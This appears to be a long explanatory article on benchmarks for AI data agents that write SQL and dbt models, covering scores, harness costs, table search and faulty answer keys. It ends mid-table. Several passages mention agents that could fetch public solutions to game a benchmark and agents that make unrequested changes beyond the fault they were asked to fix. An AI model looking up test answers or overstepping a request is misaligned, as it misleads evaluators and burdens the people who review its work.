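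Mitra explains each of DinoAI's five unsolved tasks, and three of them seem to have been impossible to pass fairly. Two had placeholder answer keys, so Paradime skipped them. In the third, conversation IDs in the answer key had lost their leading digits. For example, 156643300001311 had become 300001311. An agent that did everything right could have solved only 40 of the 43 tasks.

Stancil told Chubb that he considered the 56% useful as a baseline for comparing set-ups but not meaningful in itself. Chubb mostly compares versions of dbt Labs' own tools. For example, giving the agent a server that connects it to dbt raised the pass rate from 50% to 54%, or about two more tasks out of 43.

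Another difficulty is that the benchmark's solutions are public. The standard command for running Claude Code lets the agent fetch web pages, so it could look up the answers. Companies can also tune their products to the tasks. After its run, Altimate added advice to its agent's instructions based on the mistakes it had seen. The advice is general, and much of it is sound, but a higher score on the same tasks would now be weaker evidence of how well the agent would do on new ones.

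### Vague requests and faulty data

Stancil and his collaborators found that the wording of a request often affected its difficulty more than the type of problem did. They had expected syntax errors to be easy to repair and new models to be hard to build. But agents solved very hard problems when the request gave plenty of direction, such as what had stopped working and the database's error message. They sometimes struggled with simple problems when the request was vague, for example when it said only that something was broken.

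A benchmark author can make the same repair easy or hard by adding or removing a sentence, which is why ADE-bench can store several wordings of one request. One HelixOps task, for example, comes with and without a hint. Stancil reports this effect without figures, so its size is unclear, but it makes any claim that an agent is good at "debugging" or "modelling" harder to support.

Vague requests also made agents overeager, and they often changed other things after finding the intended fault. Mitra describes a mild case in which DinoAI had to build a table of the Formula 1 drivers with the most podium finishes. The values were right for all 20 drivers, but the agent had added columns that split the podiums into first, second and third places. DinoAI failed the task because the test compares the columns before the values.

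Whether extra work is a fault depends on the team. Altimate instructs its agent to repair every model that fails to build, including ones it has not touched. Some managers would welcome that, while others would have to review changes nobody requested in tables that other departments use.

Agents had the most trouble when they could not find the fault by reading the code. Stancil's examples include a bad value that breaks a join, a few impossibly high numbers, a filter that looks for the wrong text, and two tables that place the same customer in different states. He attributes this to models being trained heavily on programming, where the error is usually in the code. To find one bad row, an agent has to decide to query the data.

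One of DinoAI's failures shows how this happens. The task was to calculate the points that Formula 1 drivers and teams had earned, using tables of championship standings. The agent added up the points column, but standings are running totals. A team that scores 40 points in each of three races has rows of 40, 80 and 120, which add up to 240 instead of the 120 it earned. Red Bull's 2023 total came out as 10,158 instead of 860. The SQL ran normally, but it needed `MAX` instead of `SUM`. Checking one team's rows would have exposed the mistake, since the points never go down during a season.

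dbt Labs' *A Dispatch from the Jagged Frontier of Analytics Engineering* describes a similar mistake in the company's own warehouse in April 2026. An employee asked an agent to group records of software use into sessions, with a new session starting after a long enough gap. The agent wrote the five-part query correctly at the first attempt. It also joined two tables on a user ID that meant different things in each. One system used raw IDs, which can repeat across separate customer installations. The other combined each ID with the installation to make it unique. Nothing in the code or the documentation mentioned this, and all the tests passed. The employee noticed the mistake only after asking the agent how often each ID occurred, when a few turned up far too often.

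One remedy is to tell agents to look at the data. dbt Labs has written "skills", instruction files that an agent can load when needed, which include advice to preview the data before and after changing a model. Labes and Ganz report in *Make your AI better at data work with dbt's agent skills* that the skills raised ADE-bench scores from 56% to 58.5%, a difference well within chance on so few tasks. Results on particular tasks were more informative. When asked for several models at once, the agent without skills wrote six together and stopped. With the skills, it built and checked them step by step and succeeded on every attempt.

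The skills also caused a failure. They encourage agents to reuse existing calculations, which helps on the `net_mrr` task, but in another task the existing column contained a logic error. The agent without skills noticed and corrected the error, while the agent with skills sometimes reused the column unchanged.

### data-eng-bench and its hidden checks

ADE-bench's standard test compares the agent's table with a stored one. That works when the request has one correct result, but a table can match on the current data and still be badly built. The data-eng-bench benchmark, which Snowflake developed with Bespoke Labs and released in August 2026, tests more of a pipeline's behaviour.

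All 103 tasks use one synthetic retail warehouse with 579 source tables and about 8,000 columns, covering orders, finance, purchasing, marketing and stock. In 84 tasks the agent builds new models, either in an empty project or in one with dozens of production models that must keep working. In the other 19 it repairs a model with a subtle fault. The typical reference solution has four models, and the largest has 42. Many of the business rules depend on the order of events. For example, the cost of goods sold depends on whether the company assumes it sells its oldest or its newest stock first.

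After the agent finishes, a hidden program builds the agent's models and runs 10 to 50 checks on the tables. An invented task illustrates the main kinds of check. The agent must build a table of monthly revenue and average order value for each sales channel.

A check on grain would confirm that each channel has one row per month, and would catch the duplicates that a careless join creates.

A check on formulas would recalculate the average order value. If a channel takes one $100 order on Monday and nine $20 orders on Tuesday, the average is $280 ÷ 10 = $28. An agent that averaged the two daily averages, $100 and $20, would get $60.

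Edge cases include a month with no orders, where dividing by the number of orders fails and the specification may require a zero, an empty cell or no row.

The last kind of check runs the pipeline again. Many large tables are incremental, meaning that each run adds only new rows instead of rebuilding the table. For example, a model might select new orders by comparing their times with the latest one already in the table. If it includes orders with the same time as the latest one and has no way to recognise duplicates, a second run adds those orders again. If it includes only later orders, it misses any that have the same time but arrive afterwards. Altimate's instructions warn against including only later orders because this drops rows without an error. A test that builds the table only once would not detect the duplicates.

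For the hardest tasks, the checks also recalculate the expected result separately in Python. This offers some protection against faulty answer keys like those in ELT-Bench, although the Python could contain mistakes too. Snowflake Labs acknowledges that the result of one *data-eng-bench* task, on time zones, can depend on the order of the rows when it runs on DuckDB.

An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every check, so its score on this benchmark is not the share of the work it did correctly. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each check independently, it would solve 90% of tasks with 10 checks but only 61% of tasks with 50. Real checks are not independent, since a wrong grain can cause a dozen of them to fail at once.

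### What the model and the harness each add

Snowflake ran three models in several harnesses, with three attempts at each task. CoCo is its newer name for Cortex Code.

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Pass^3 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | CoCo | 73.8% | 64.1% | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 69.6% | 60.2% | $2.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CoCo | 64.1% | 55.3% | $0.36 |
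| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.5% | 49.5% | $0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | CoCo | 56.6% | 40.8% | $0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 40.8% | $1.53 |

The best combination, Opus 5 in CoCo, solved 73.8% of tasks on an average attempt and 64.1% on all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 40% if every task had been equally hard for it, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded on 228 of 309 attempts, and 198 of those successes came from the 66 tasks it solved every time. The other 30 came from the remaining 37 tasks, with at most two per task, so it solved between 15 and 30 of those tasks at least once and never solved the other 7 to 22.

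The choice of model affected quality more than the choice of harness. Within CoCo, scores spanned 17 points from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5. Replacing CoCo with the model maker's own harness lowered scores by about four points with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly four tasks out of 103, and did not lower them with Sonnet 5. Chance could account for much of these small harness gaps, which make it even less likely that the harness alone produced Paradime's 49-point gap on ADE-bench.

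The harness had a much clearer effect on cost. With Opus 5, Claude Code cost 3.9 times as much per attempt as CoCo. Snowflake found that CoCo explored first, then wrote the models, checked them once and stopped. Claude Code kept reading files while it wrote, ran more queries to check the result, and more often repeated the checks in DuckDB, although the warehouse was in Snowflake. The DuckDB checks were wasted in this test, because the instructions mentioned DuckDB as a distraction. The extra checks of the finished tables are harder to judge. Claude Code scored no higher on these tasks, but agents that never look at the data make the mistakes that Stancil describes.

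Snowflake sells CoCo, helped write the tasks and ran the comparison on its own database, which CoCo's designers know best. Someone with no stake in the results still needs to confirm them. That should be feasible because the benchmark is open source, its standard configuration for Claude Code blocks web searches so that agents can't look up solutions, and all 103 tasks also run on DuckDB without a Snowflake account.

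## Can agents find the right tables in a large warehouse?

The `net_mrr` task in ADE-bench specifies which table the agent has to change. Most business questions don't specify a table, so the agent has to find the tables and columns it needs. This is table selection, which text-to-SQL researchers call schema linking. Most of the benchmarks described so far hardly test it, because their databases contain few distinct kinds of table.

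### Why the right table is hard to recognise

InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (roughly "From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis", 2026) is a developer's account of building a data agent at a company with about a million tables in regular use. The first version searched for tables whose descriptions were close in meaning to the question. Each layer of the warehouse held many tables with nearly the same structure, and the search often returned ones that seemed relevant but were wrong.

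Databases also store copies of data on purpose. A materialised view is a query result that the database saves as a table, so people can read it without rerunning the query. Such a copy may leave out some rows or lag behind its source. *RUBICON* (Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "schema rot" for redundant views, overlapping tables and opaque names.

Many table names make sense only to the team that chose them. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) reports that Amazon employees ask about approved time off, while the tables have names like `f_pto_agg`, which shares no words with the question.

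The same in-house term can also refer to different tables for different people. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that LinkedIn staff use to query a store of millions of tables. An employee who works on notifications and one who works on search mean different figures when they ask for the "click-through rate".

Finally, the schema may be too large for an agent to read. *DoubleAgent* (Elkholy, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) used a database with 485 tables and 71,819 columns. If each column's name and type take ten tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the schema alone is about 720,000 tokens. For a warehouse the size of OpenAI's, with 90,000 tables of 20 columns each, it would be 18 million.

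### Three ways to supply the schema

The simplest method is to put the whole schema in the prompt. This leaves out no tables, but the model must pick the few it needs from a long list, and the company pays to process that list with every question. In *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026) found that a single GPT-5-mini call cost 32 times as much when the prompt contained 15 tables from large private warehouses as when it contained a small Spider schema.

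The second method is retrieval: a search program picks a subset of tables, and the model sees only those. Rao and Gopinath (2026), in *NIFT-SQL*, describe a typical version. It turns each table's name and columns into one line of text. An embedding model then converts every line, and the question, into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. A second score counts shared words. With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the program ranks tables by

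0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.4 × shared words.

A table with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.62, and one with 0.5 and 1.0 gets 0.70, so the second ranks higher. If the search misses a table, a model with no tools can't recover it.

In the third method, the agent explores the database with tools. It lists the tables, opens the promising ones, looks at a few rows and runs trial queries. It can correct an early mistake, but each step takes time and money, and it may stop at the first table that looks plausible. Many systems combine the methods. The agent built by Elkholy and colleagues starts from a search and can then open the full column list of any table.

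### Recall, complete sets and discovery

Table recall is the share of the needed tables that a system finds. Suppose a search program returns five tables for each of three questions:

| Question | Tables needed | Needed tables among the five | Recall | All found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders came in last month? | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| What did we refund in each region? | 2 | 2 | 100% | yes |
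| Which customers are profitable after support costs? | 5 | 4 | 80% | no |

Average recall is 93%, but the model gets all the tables it needs for only two of the three questions. Rao and Gopinath therefore report the share of questions for which all the needed tables appear among the top results. This share falls further below average recall as questions require more tables. If a search finds each table with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all five tables in a set only 59% of the time.

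Brown uses a looser measure, discovery rate, for agents that explore. It is how often the agent's SQL reads any table in a certain part of the warehouse when the question needs that part. If ten questions need the support tables and the agent queries at least one support table on eight of them, its discovery rate is 80%, even if it picked the wrong support table each time.

All three measures depend on a list of needed tables, which is debatable because near-copies of a table may also give the right answer. LinkedIn's test set allows for this by accepting several answers to 60% of its questions.

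### BEAVER: questions from private warehouses

*BEAVER* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from three warehouses that language models are unlikely to have seen in training. The first belongs to the IT department of an academic institution and covers courses, staff, libraries and buildings. The second supports a research laboratory's computing cluster, and the third helps run a residence, including its check-ins and parcels. The current version contains 812 tables, an average of about 100 per database, compared with seven in BIRD.

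One question asks for rooms in the "Stata building". The rooms table identifies buildings only by a key, so the system has to look in another table to learn that the Ray and Maria Stata Center is building 32. It must also link the room's key to the `MEET_PLACE` column in the course tables, although the schema doesn't declare that the two columns match.

Privacy rules limited the researchers to one month of query logs and reports, from which they obtained 254 questions with gold queries. They created another 8,874 by extracting patterns from the real queries and having GPT-5.2 combine them, and experts checked the results. According to BEAVER's project page, 7,978 of the 9,128 questions are public and the rest form a private test set.

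The best score in the paper is 11.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReFoRCE, a harness that explores columns and generates several candidate queries. The same harness had earlier scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0 with an older model. Tests published in 2026 have not done better. Akbaş and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 621 of the questions. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 questions, with a search program choosing the tables.

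| Test | System | Tables from search | Tables, columns and links given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | ReFoRCE, average of seven models | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Akbaş and colleagues | One prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Akbaş and colleagues | MAC-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| *Beyond the Harness* | One prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | not tested |
| *Beyond the Harness* | The same, with improved notes on the tables | 9.0% | not tested |

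None of these runs used a model as strong as the top models on Brown's benchmark, and most gave the model little or no freedom to explore, so the results probably understate what a current agent could do.

As the last column shows, giving the system the right tables, columns and links at least doubles its score, but it still fails on more than 80% of the questions. BEAVER's queries are long, with 5.7 joins on average. ReFoRCE solved 32.0% of the questions that need in-house knowledge but only a simple query, and 7.2% of those that need a complex query but no such knowledge. BEAVER's low scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can't find tables, since these systems fail more often on complex SQL.

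The grading may also be too strict for some questions. Akgül and colleagues classed 95 of the 209 questions in an earlier release of BEAVER as open-ended, meaning that more than one query is valid. BEAVER's annotators were told to remove such ambiguity, and each question needed a majority vote from its reviewers.

Rao and Gopinath, of the software company SAP, tested the search step by itself on that earlier release, which has 463 tables. The gold query for a question uses 4.4 tables on average, and ordinary search placed all of them in its top 15 for only 30.4% of the questions.

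They then trained two small models on some of the benchmark's own questions, one to improve the search and one to judge whether a question needs a particular table. Together, the models found all the needed tables for 69.2% of the test questions. The improved search alone, trained on the same examples, reached 61.1%. On real questions from a newer release, it beat the combination at 15 tables. Most of the gain seems to come from the examples. A company that has kept a few dozen verified questions with their SQL could use the same method.

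### Do agents depend on readable names?

BEAVER differs from public benchmarks in its table and column names, size, subject matter and queries, so its scores cannot show how much each difference matters. Elkholy and colleagues tested the effect of names alone. They took 276 questions on 50 databases from Spider 2.0-Snow, kept the questions and data the same, and replaced each word in the table and column names with a short German abbreviation, in the style of SAP's business software. For example, `TOTAL_AMOUNT` became `GSM_BTG`, from *Gesamt* (total) and *Betrag* (amount).

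Spider-Agent, the harness from Spider 2.0's makers, ran on GPT-5-mini. Its score fell from 41.6% to 10.9% without access to the benchmark's documents, and from 53.6% to 29.3% with access.

The researchers also built their own agent, DoubleAgent, which can consult a knowledge graph. Here that is a kind of dictionary that links each abbreviation to its meaning, a description and the columns it probably joins to. All the agents in this table had the documents:

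| Agent | Readable names | Obscured names | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Agent | 53.6% | 29.3% | 24.3 |
| DoubleAgent without the dictionary | 54.4% | 40.9% | 13.5 |
| DoubleAgent with the dictionary | 60.4% | 55.1% | 5.3 |

In the second row, without a dictionary, DoubleAgent lost about half as much as Spider-Agent, although both used the same model. It ran 10.6 queries per question, compared with 4.2 for Spider-Agent, and worked out many names by trial and error. An agent that looks at the data can partly make up for bad names, since a column of values like "2024-03-01" is clearly a date whatever its name.

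Most companies should expect a smaller benefit from a dictionary, because the researchers built this one from the original readable names, so it covered every table and was usually right. Part of the loss may also come from unfamiliarity, since many Spider 2.0 questions use well-known public datasets, and renaming `TOTAL_AMOUNT` makes it harder for a model to recognise a dataset from its training. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and a stronger one might guess more of the abbreviations.

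### The needed tables, a search result or the full schema

In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) compared ways of supplying the schema, using data from Intel, which collects measurements from millions of computers. They used 25 of the chip maker's more than 100 tables and 30 questions based on queries its analysts had written. They gave GPT-4.1 the schema for either the tables in the gold query, the top ten tables from a search, or all 25.

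With a basic prompt, the model answered 13 of the 30 questions correctly when given only the tables it needed, 13 with the top ten tables and 11 with all 25. The score fell to eight when the search returned only three tables, so leaving out a needed table did more harm than adding a dozen unneeded ones.

The researchers then added written descriptions of the tables and columns. The scores rose to 17 with only the needed tables, 19 with the top ten and 19 with all 25, so with descriptions the model did no worse on the full schema. The needed tables gave a clear advantage only when the model also had example queries and an automatic check on its SQL. That set-up scored 27, while the best set-up with the top ten scored 22.

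The experiment has only 30 questions, so a difference of two or three means little. Intel's questions also need only 1.67 tables on average, so a search that returns ten of the 25 tables rarely misses one. Giving the system the full schema might do much more harm with 1,000 tables. The experiment shows that a system can have exactly the right tables and still fail on more than half of the questions because it doesn't understand the columns.

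### ClickHouse's 18 tables

Brown's benchmark for ClickHouse gives 28 models 201 questions and no schema in advance, so it directly tests how well they explore the data. To protect customers, it runs on a synthetic copy of part of the warehouse, with invented names and scaled billing figures. The copy has 18 tables and 865 columns.

The marts cover product use and billing, and a typical question needs one of them. The other tables come from Salesforce and hold customer records such as accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They account for 746 of the 865 columns, and 83 of the questions depend on them. To count a customer's support cases, for example, an agent has to look up the organisation by name, match it to an account and find that account's cases.

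Brown expected these 83 questions to separate the strong models from the weak ones, but most recent models did about as well on them as on the others. Models in the top half of the ranking found the customer records on 87% to 98% of the questions that needed them. Weaker models often failed before reaching the join. Gemini 2.5 Pro queried the customer records on only 55% of the 83 questions, and its pass rate was 20 points lower on these questions than on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash found them on 47%, and its gap was nine points.

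Finding the group did not guarantee using it well. Gemini 3.5 Flash queried the customer records on all 83 questions and still did seven points worse on them. That drop could be chance, since comparing 83 questions with 118 has a sampling error of six or seven points, but the 20-point drop is less likely to be.

Brown sorted wrong answers into five causes. The most common was a wrong plan, and the others were wrong data, a wrong implementation, SQL that would not run and no attempt. Wrong data, such as the wrong column or grain, accounted for 28% of Claude Fable 5.1's failures and 19% to 23% among models with similar scores.

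Fable 5.1's 28% is the highest share of any model, but Fable 5.1 also had the fewest failures. It answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and got about 47 wrong, so 28% is at most 13 questions. A model with 50 failures and a share of 21% would have 10 or 11, which is two or three fewer.

These shares may also understate the trouble agents have finding tables. An agent that never finds the customer records will usually leave them out of its plan or give up, and either could count as a different kind of failure. The two Gemini 2.5 models that often missed the records also had the highest shares of failures with no attempt, 34% for Flash and 27% for Pro.

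Using the wrong data was a rarer cause of failure in the tests by Ma and colleagues, probably because most of their datasets have few tables. Brown's agents had to search 865 columns, many of them in customer records that describe the same organisations at different levels of detail.

Even so, 18 tables is a small warehouse. An agent can list them all in one step and read every column list in a few more. Brown also dropped questions that the copied tables could not answer, which cut the set from 475 to 243, and later checks reduced it to 201. The agent therefore never has to choose between the 18 tables and the rest of the real warehouse. A discovery rate of 98% is weak evidence of how well an agent would find the right tables among thousands.

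### Searching among thousands or millions of tables

Companies with very large warehouses report much weaker results for search. InfoQ describes one team's first version, which indexed the million tables in regular use. The team measured it by mean reciprocal rank, the average score across searches when the right table earns 1 point for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. On a simplified test of about 50 questions, the search scored about 0.56, and fewer than 40% of the resulting queries were correct.

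The team then replaced the single search with three steps. The agent first identifies the area of the business, which narrows a million tables to a few hundred. It then ranks the tables in that area by meaning and by how often people use them. Finally, it loads the full columns of only the best one to three. For a question about yesterday's sales in Southeast Asia, it would choose the marketplace orders area, then a table of order details and one of daily sales. After each of the first two steps, it asks the user to confirm the choice.

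LinkedIn's system also narrows the choice of tables first, based on which ones each team uses. Chen, Bundele and colleagues grouped tables by who had queried them over three months. When somebody asks a question, the system starts from the groups their team uses, picks 20 tables and has a language model cut them to seven. The researchers tested it on 133 questions, with GPT-4o as the main model, and removed one source of information after another. A language model graded the answers.

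| Information available | Table recall | Answers correct or nearly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Table schemas only | 45% | 9% |
| Plus the groups of tables that teams use | 56% | 11% |
| Plus descriptions and other notes on tables and columns | 60% | 24% |
| Plus example queries | 76% | 49% |
| Plus company knowledge, popularity and common joins | 78% | 48% |

Example queries helped most, raising recall by 16 points and doubling the share of good answers. A past query shows which of several similar tables people chose for a similar question, information the schema lacks. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences, such as the one between the last two rows, are probably noise.

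At Amazon, Akgül and colleagues rely on past queries even more. They had a system for 240 tables with no documentation, which they selected from thousands because people queried them often. From about 500,000 past queries, the system works out which tables people join, and a language model writes a description of each table. It then lists the business concepts that the table covers and compares them with those in the question:

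score = concepts in both the question and the table ÷ concepts in the question.

If a question mentions employees, time off and approval rates, a table that covers all three scores 1, and one that covers only employees and salaries scores 1/3. The system then follows the usual joins from the highest-scoring tables to find others that the question needs but doesn't mention.

Two data engineers compared the new system's queries with those of a system that used ordinary search, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new system on 70% of the questions and the old one on 10%. The test had only 35 questions, and a language model wrote 25 of them. The researchers also left thousands of tables out of the search.

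On BEAVER, 95.7% of the new system's queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for ordinary search. These figures do not measure whether the answers were correct. An LLM judge that scored the queries on several criteria preferred the new system on 95 questions and ordinary search on 71, a much narrower lead. BEAVER came without query logs for the system to learn from, so the researchers generated the descriptions from its schema files.

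Elkholy and colleagues found a similar problem of scale outside SQL. They tested their agent on 516 questions about a real SAP system, which provides data through thousands of separate services. The dictionary raised the share of correct requests from 31.8% to 46.9%. In a preliminary analysis, choosing the wrong service was the largest source of remaining errors.

Wenz and colleagues conclude that people should name the source and the table themselves and write only the conditions in ordinary language. Otherwise, they write, "there is little hope for acceptable accuracy". Naming the table would avoid the search, but many of the people who most need a data agent can't do it. LinkedIn, for example, built its chatbot for employees who can read a chart but know little or nothing about the tables behind it.

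## What happens when the data are inconsistent or split across systems?

An agent can find the right tables and still be unable to combine them, for example when one system lists a customer as 123 and another as C-00123. The date that a question depends on may appear only in the text of a support ticket. Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) to test how agents handle such data. Most of the team works at the University of California, Berkeley, or at Hasura, which sells a data agent called PromptQL.

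### What makes company questions hard

Hasura staff interviewed customers in six industries: technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, subscription software and healthcare. They collected questions people had put to their data agents and asked how the companies stored the relevant data. Researchers from Berkeley and Hasura independently labelled the difficulties in each question, then discussed the labels until they agreed on the main themes.

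One theme was open-ended advice, such as "What should I do to improve my support process?" The team left these questions out, along with any that depend on live web services, which can return something different on every run. The remaining material gave the benchmark four properties:

| Property | Example | Questions with it (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| Several databases | Books are in one database system and their reviews in another | 104 |
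| Mismatched join keys | The same book is `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in the other | 76 |
| Facts buried in text | A book's publication date appears only in a descriptive sentence | 87 |
| Domain knowledge | Stock volatility requires prices adjusted for splits and dividends | 64 |

A join key is a column that lets a database match the rows of two tables. Domain knowledge includes general expertise and in-house definitions. For example, a company might define a "power user" as someone in the top fifth for feature use who also manages several projects and logs in often.

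### Damaging clean data on purpose

The customers' data were confidential, so the researchers took public datasets and damaged them in the ways the customers had described. The book-review dataset began as two clean tables, one of books and one of reviews. The researchers removed the columns for publisher and publication date, and had a language model write the removed values into sentences in a new `details` column. They then gave the book identifiers different prefixes in the two tables, and put the books in PostgreSQL and the reviews in SQLite, which are different database systems.

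One question about these data is which decade's books have the highest average rating. A short SQL query would answer it on the original tables, but on the damaged ones the agent must query each system separately, strip the prefixes, match the books to their reviews in Python and find a year in each sentence before it can calculate the averages.

Each dataset comes with two text files for the agent. One lists the databases, tables and columns. The other gives hints about problems in the data, for example that the two book identifiers refer to the same books although their formats differ.

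Other datasets have different problems. In a set of sales and support records, a quarter of the ID fields end in stray spaces. In a set of software vulnerabilities, one version number can appear as `9.0.71`, `9.0,71` or `v9_0_71`. Some facts are buried in text and follow a single pattern, such as a number that always comes before the word "stars". For others, the agent has to read each row, for example to sort news articles by topic.

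Inconsistent IDs can cause errors that are obvious or hard to notice. Joining `bid_123` directly to `bref_123` returns no rows, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. But if a quarter of the IDs in one table end in a stray space and those in the other don't, the join drops a quarter of the rows and the total still looks plausible.

This problem is worse in one vulnerability question, which asks how many entries in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws have no matching record in a second database. Every ID the agent fails to clean looks like a missing record and adds one to the count.

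### The checking scripts

Damaging clean data makes the answer key easier to get right. For DAB, two authors wrote Python code that computed each answer from the original tables, so they never had to solve the task on the damaged data. One author also inspected every question, and Hasura's team independently ran the questions again. The annotators of BIRD and Spider 2.0 had no clean original to work from.

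A short script then checks each reply by searching it for the correct answer. If the answer is a list, every item must appear. A reply passes even if it also contains wrong answers. For example, one question asks which English-language books in "Literature & Fiction" have a perfect average rating, and the correct list has 15 titles. An agent that forgot the rating condition would return a longer list that is useless to a manager, but it would pass as long as all 15 titles were in it.

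The researchers accepted this weakness because catching extra items would take a person or an LLM judge, and they wanted a check that always gives the same result for the same answer. The weakness probably raises scores on questions that ask for lists, but nobody has measured by how much. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring the agent to produce a complete table, which a program can compare with the expected one. The benchmark served as the test for a 2026 competition at KDD, a data-mining conference.

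### Scores on the 104 questions

Ma and colleagues gave the 104 questions to three agents, with five attempts per question: GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop with four tools. GPT-5.5 had the best pass@1, at 57%. DAB averages scores within each of its 17 datasets and then across datasets, so a dataset with two questions counts as much as one with 13.

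Models seem to do much worse when the damage to join keys varies from row to row. In two datasets, the book reviews and a set of Yelp reviews, the keys differ in the same way in every row. With the descriptions but not the hints, GPT-5.5 averaged about 96% on these two datasets and 53% on six others where the damage varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83% to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 73% to about 46%. The vulnerability questions were the hardest in these six datasets, with scores of 18%, 8% and 0% for the three models in the same order.

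These datasets differ in other ways, so the damage may not explain the whole gap. But the high scores on regular damage fit Hex's finding that agents can handle messy data when the intent of a request is clear.

None of the three agents solved any of the three patents questions. One of the questions asks which technology areas had their peak in patent filings in 2022, as measured by a moving average that gives each year's filings a weight of 0.2 and the previous year's average a weight of 0.8. The filing dates appear within text, in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019".

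Missed dates can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose an area had 10 filings in 2020, 20 in 2021 and 20 in 2022. The average starts at 10, rises to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, and then to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6, so the best year is 2022. If the agent's date search misses half of the 2022 filings, the last figure becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6. The best year is now 2021, so the area drops off the list, and the agent fails the question even if that is its only error.

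On a set of 54 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt and 75% of the time when one success in five attempts was enough, but the success rate on the patents questions remained at zero.

### What happens without the documentation

The researchers also ran the agents without the hints, and then without the hints or the descriptions. Removing both lowered pass@1 by at most five points compared with the full documentation.

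| Files supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| Neither | 43% | 55% | 47% |

The agents largely made up for the missing documentation by exploring. GPT-5.5 made about seven exploratory calls per question with full documentation and about ten with none, while Gemini went from about seven to 14.5. The databases are easy to explore, since most have only a few tables with readable column names such as `title` and `price`. In tests by Elkholy and colleagues on a warehouse with opaque names, removing the documentation did far more harm.

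Losses on some datasets were much larger than the average. Without descriptions, Claude's score on a set of US government contracts fell from 40% to zero. On a set of scientific and public records, it fell from 56% to 16%, while GPT-5.5 lost only six points. Some of these runs were incomplete, so the figures may change.

Ma and colleagues found one case in which a hint misled an agent, and Claude's average was slightly higher without the hints. Claude succeeded in only one of its 15 attempts at the patents questions, and in that attempt it had neither file. Differences this small are probably due to chance, but they don't suggest that more detailed hints would have solved the hard questions.

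The experiment shows less about business knowledge than the small drop suggests. Many of the sales questions state the relevant company rule, so the agent had it even without the hints file. One question, for example, defines the sales cycle as the number of days between the creation of an opportunity and the date the company signed the contract.

### How the agents fail

Three authors first read 30 failed attempts on the book questions and agreed on a set of causes. GPT-5 then labelled a larger set of failures, using the agent's full log and the correct answer. Of 196 wrong answers in the current version, 57% came from faulty implementation, 31% from a wrong plan and 11% from wrong data.

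A typical implementation fault is a regular expression (a text search pattern) that matches the wrong text. For example, an agent might look for a book's year by searching for any four digits that begin with 19 or 20 and taking the smallest match. If the description reads "published in 2015, ISBN 978-0-1984-2163-4", the search finds both 2015 and 1984, and the agent files the book under the 1980s. In a medical dataset, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", which misclassified patients. Both errors were silent because the programs ran normally.

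In the first round of tests, on older models, every agent relied on regular expressions to extract facts from text. None used a date parser or asked a language model to read the rows. The researchers suggest giving agents such tools alongside SQL and Python. That seems sensible for the patents questions, where no single pattern fits all the dates.

An agent's plan can be wrong because it leaves out a condition or adds an unwanted one. Asked for highly rated children's books, one agent read only 200 reviews and 500 books, although the question did not call for a limit. Shreya Shankar, one of the researchers, reported in a talk that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it (summarised in Husain, 2026, *Evals for Data Agents*). A better search for tables would not stop agents from doing this.

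One of the published examples is less clearly a mistake. The question was simply which decade had "the highest average rating" among those with at least ten rated books. An agent averaged the books' average ratings, so each book counted once, whereas the answer key uses the average of all the reviews. Either calculation is a defensible reading of the question, although the researchers had tried to give every question a single answer.

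The low share for wrong data also depends on how the causes were defined. GPT-5 could choose "wrong data" only if the agent's plan was sound, and it normally had to pick only one cause. An attempt with a bad plan and the wrong table would therefore count as a bad plan.

Of 1,147 wrong answers from older models, 45% came from faulty implementation, 40% from wrong plans and 15% from wrong data. Planning errors seem to make up a smaller share of the newer agents' failures, but the harnesses and many of the questions changed too.

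### Why some scores are much higher

Other scores reported in 2026 are much higher than 57%. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reports 94.67% on DAB for the company Permute's system, which ranked first among 40 leaderboard entries. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark.

The first version had 54 questions on 12 datasets, and the leaderboard used those. Ma and colleagues later added five datasets with ten questions each. The table compares the main results:

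| Questions | System | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 54, first tests | Gemini 3 Pro in a simple loop | 38% |
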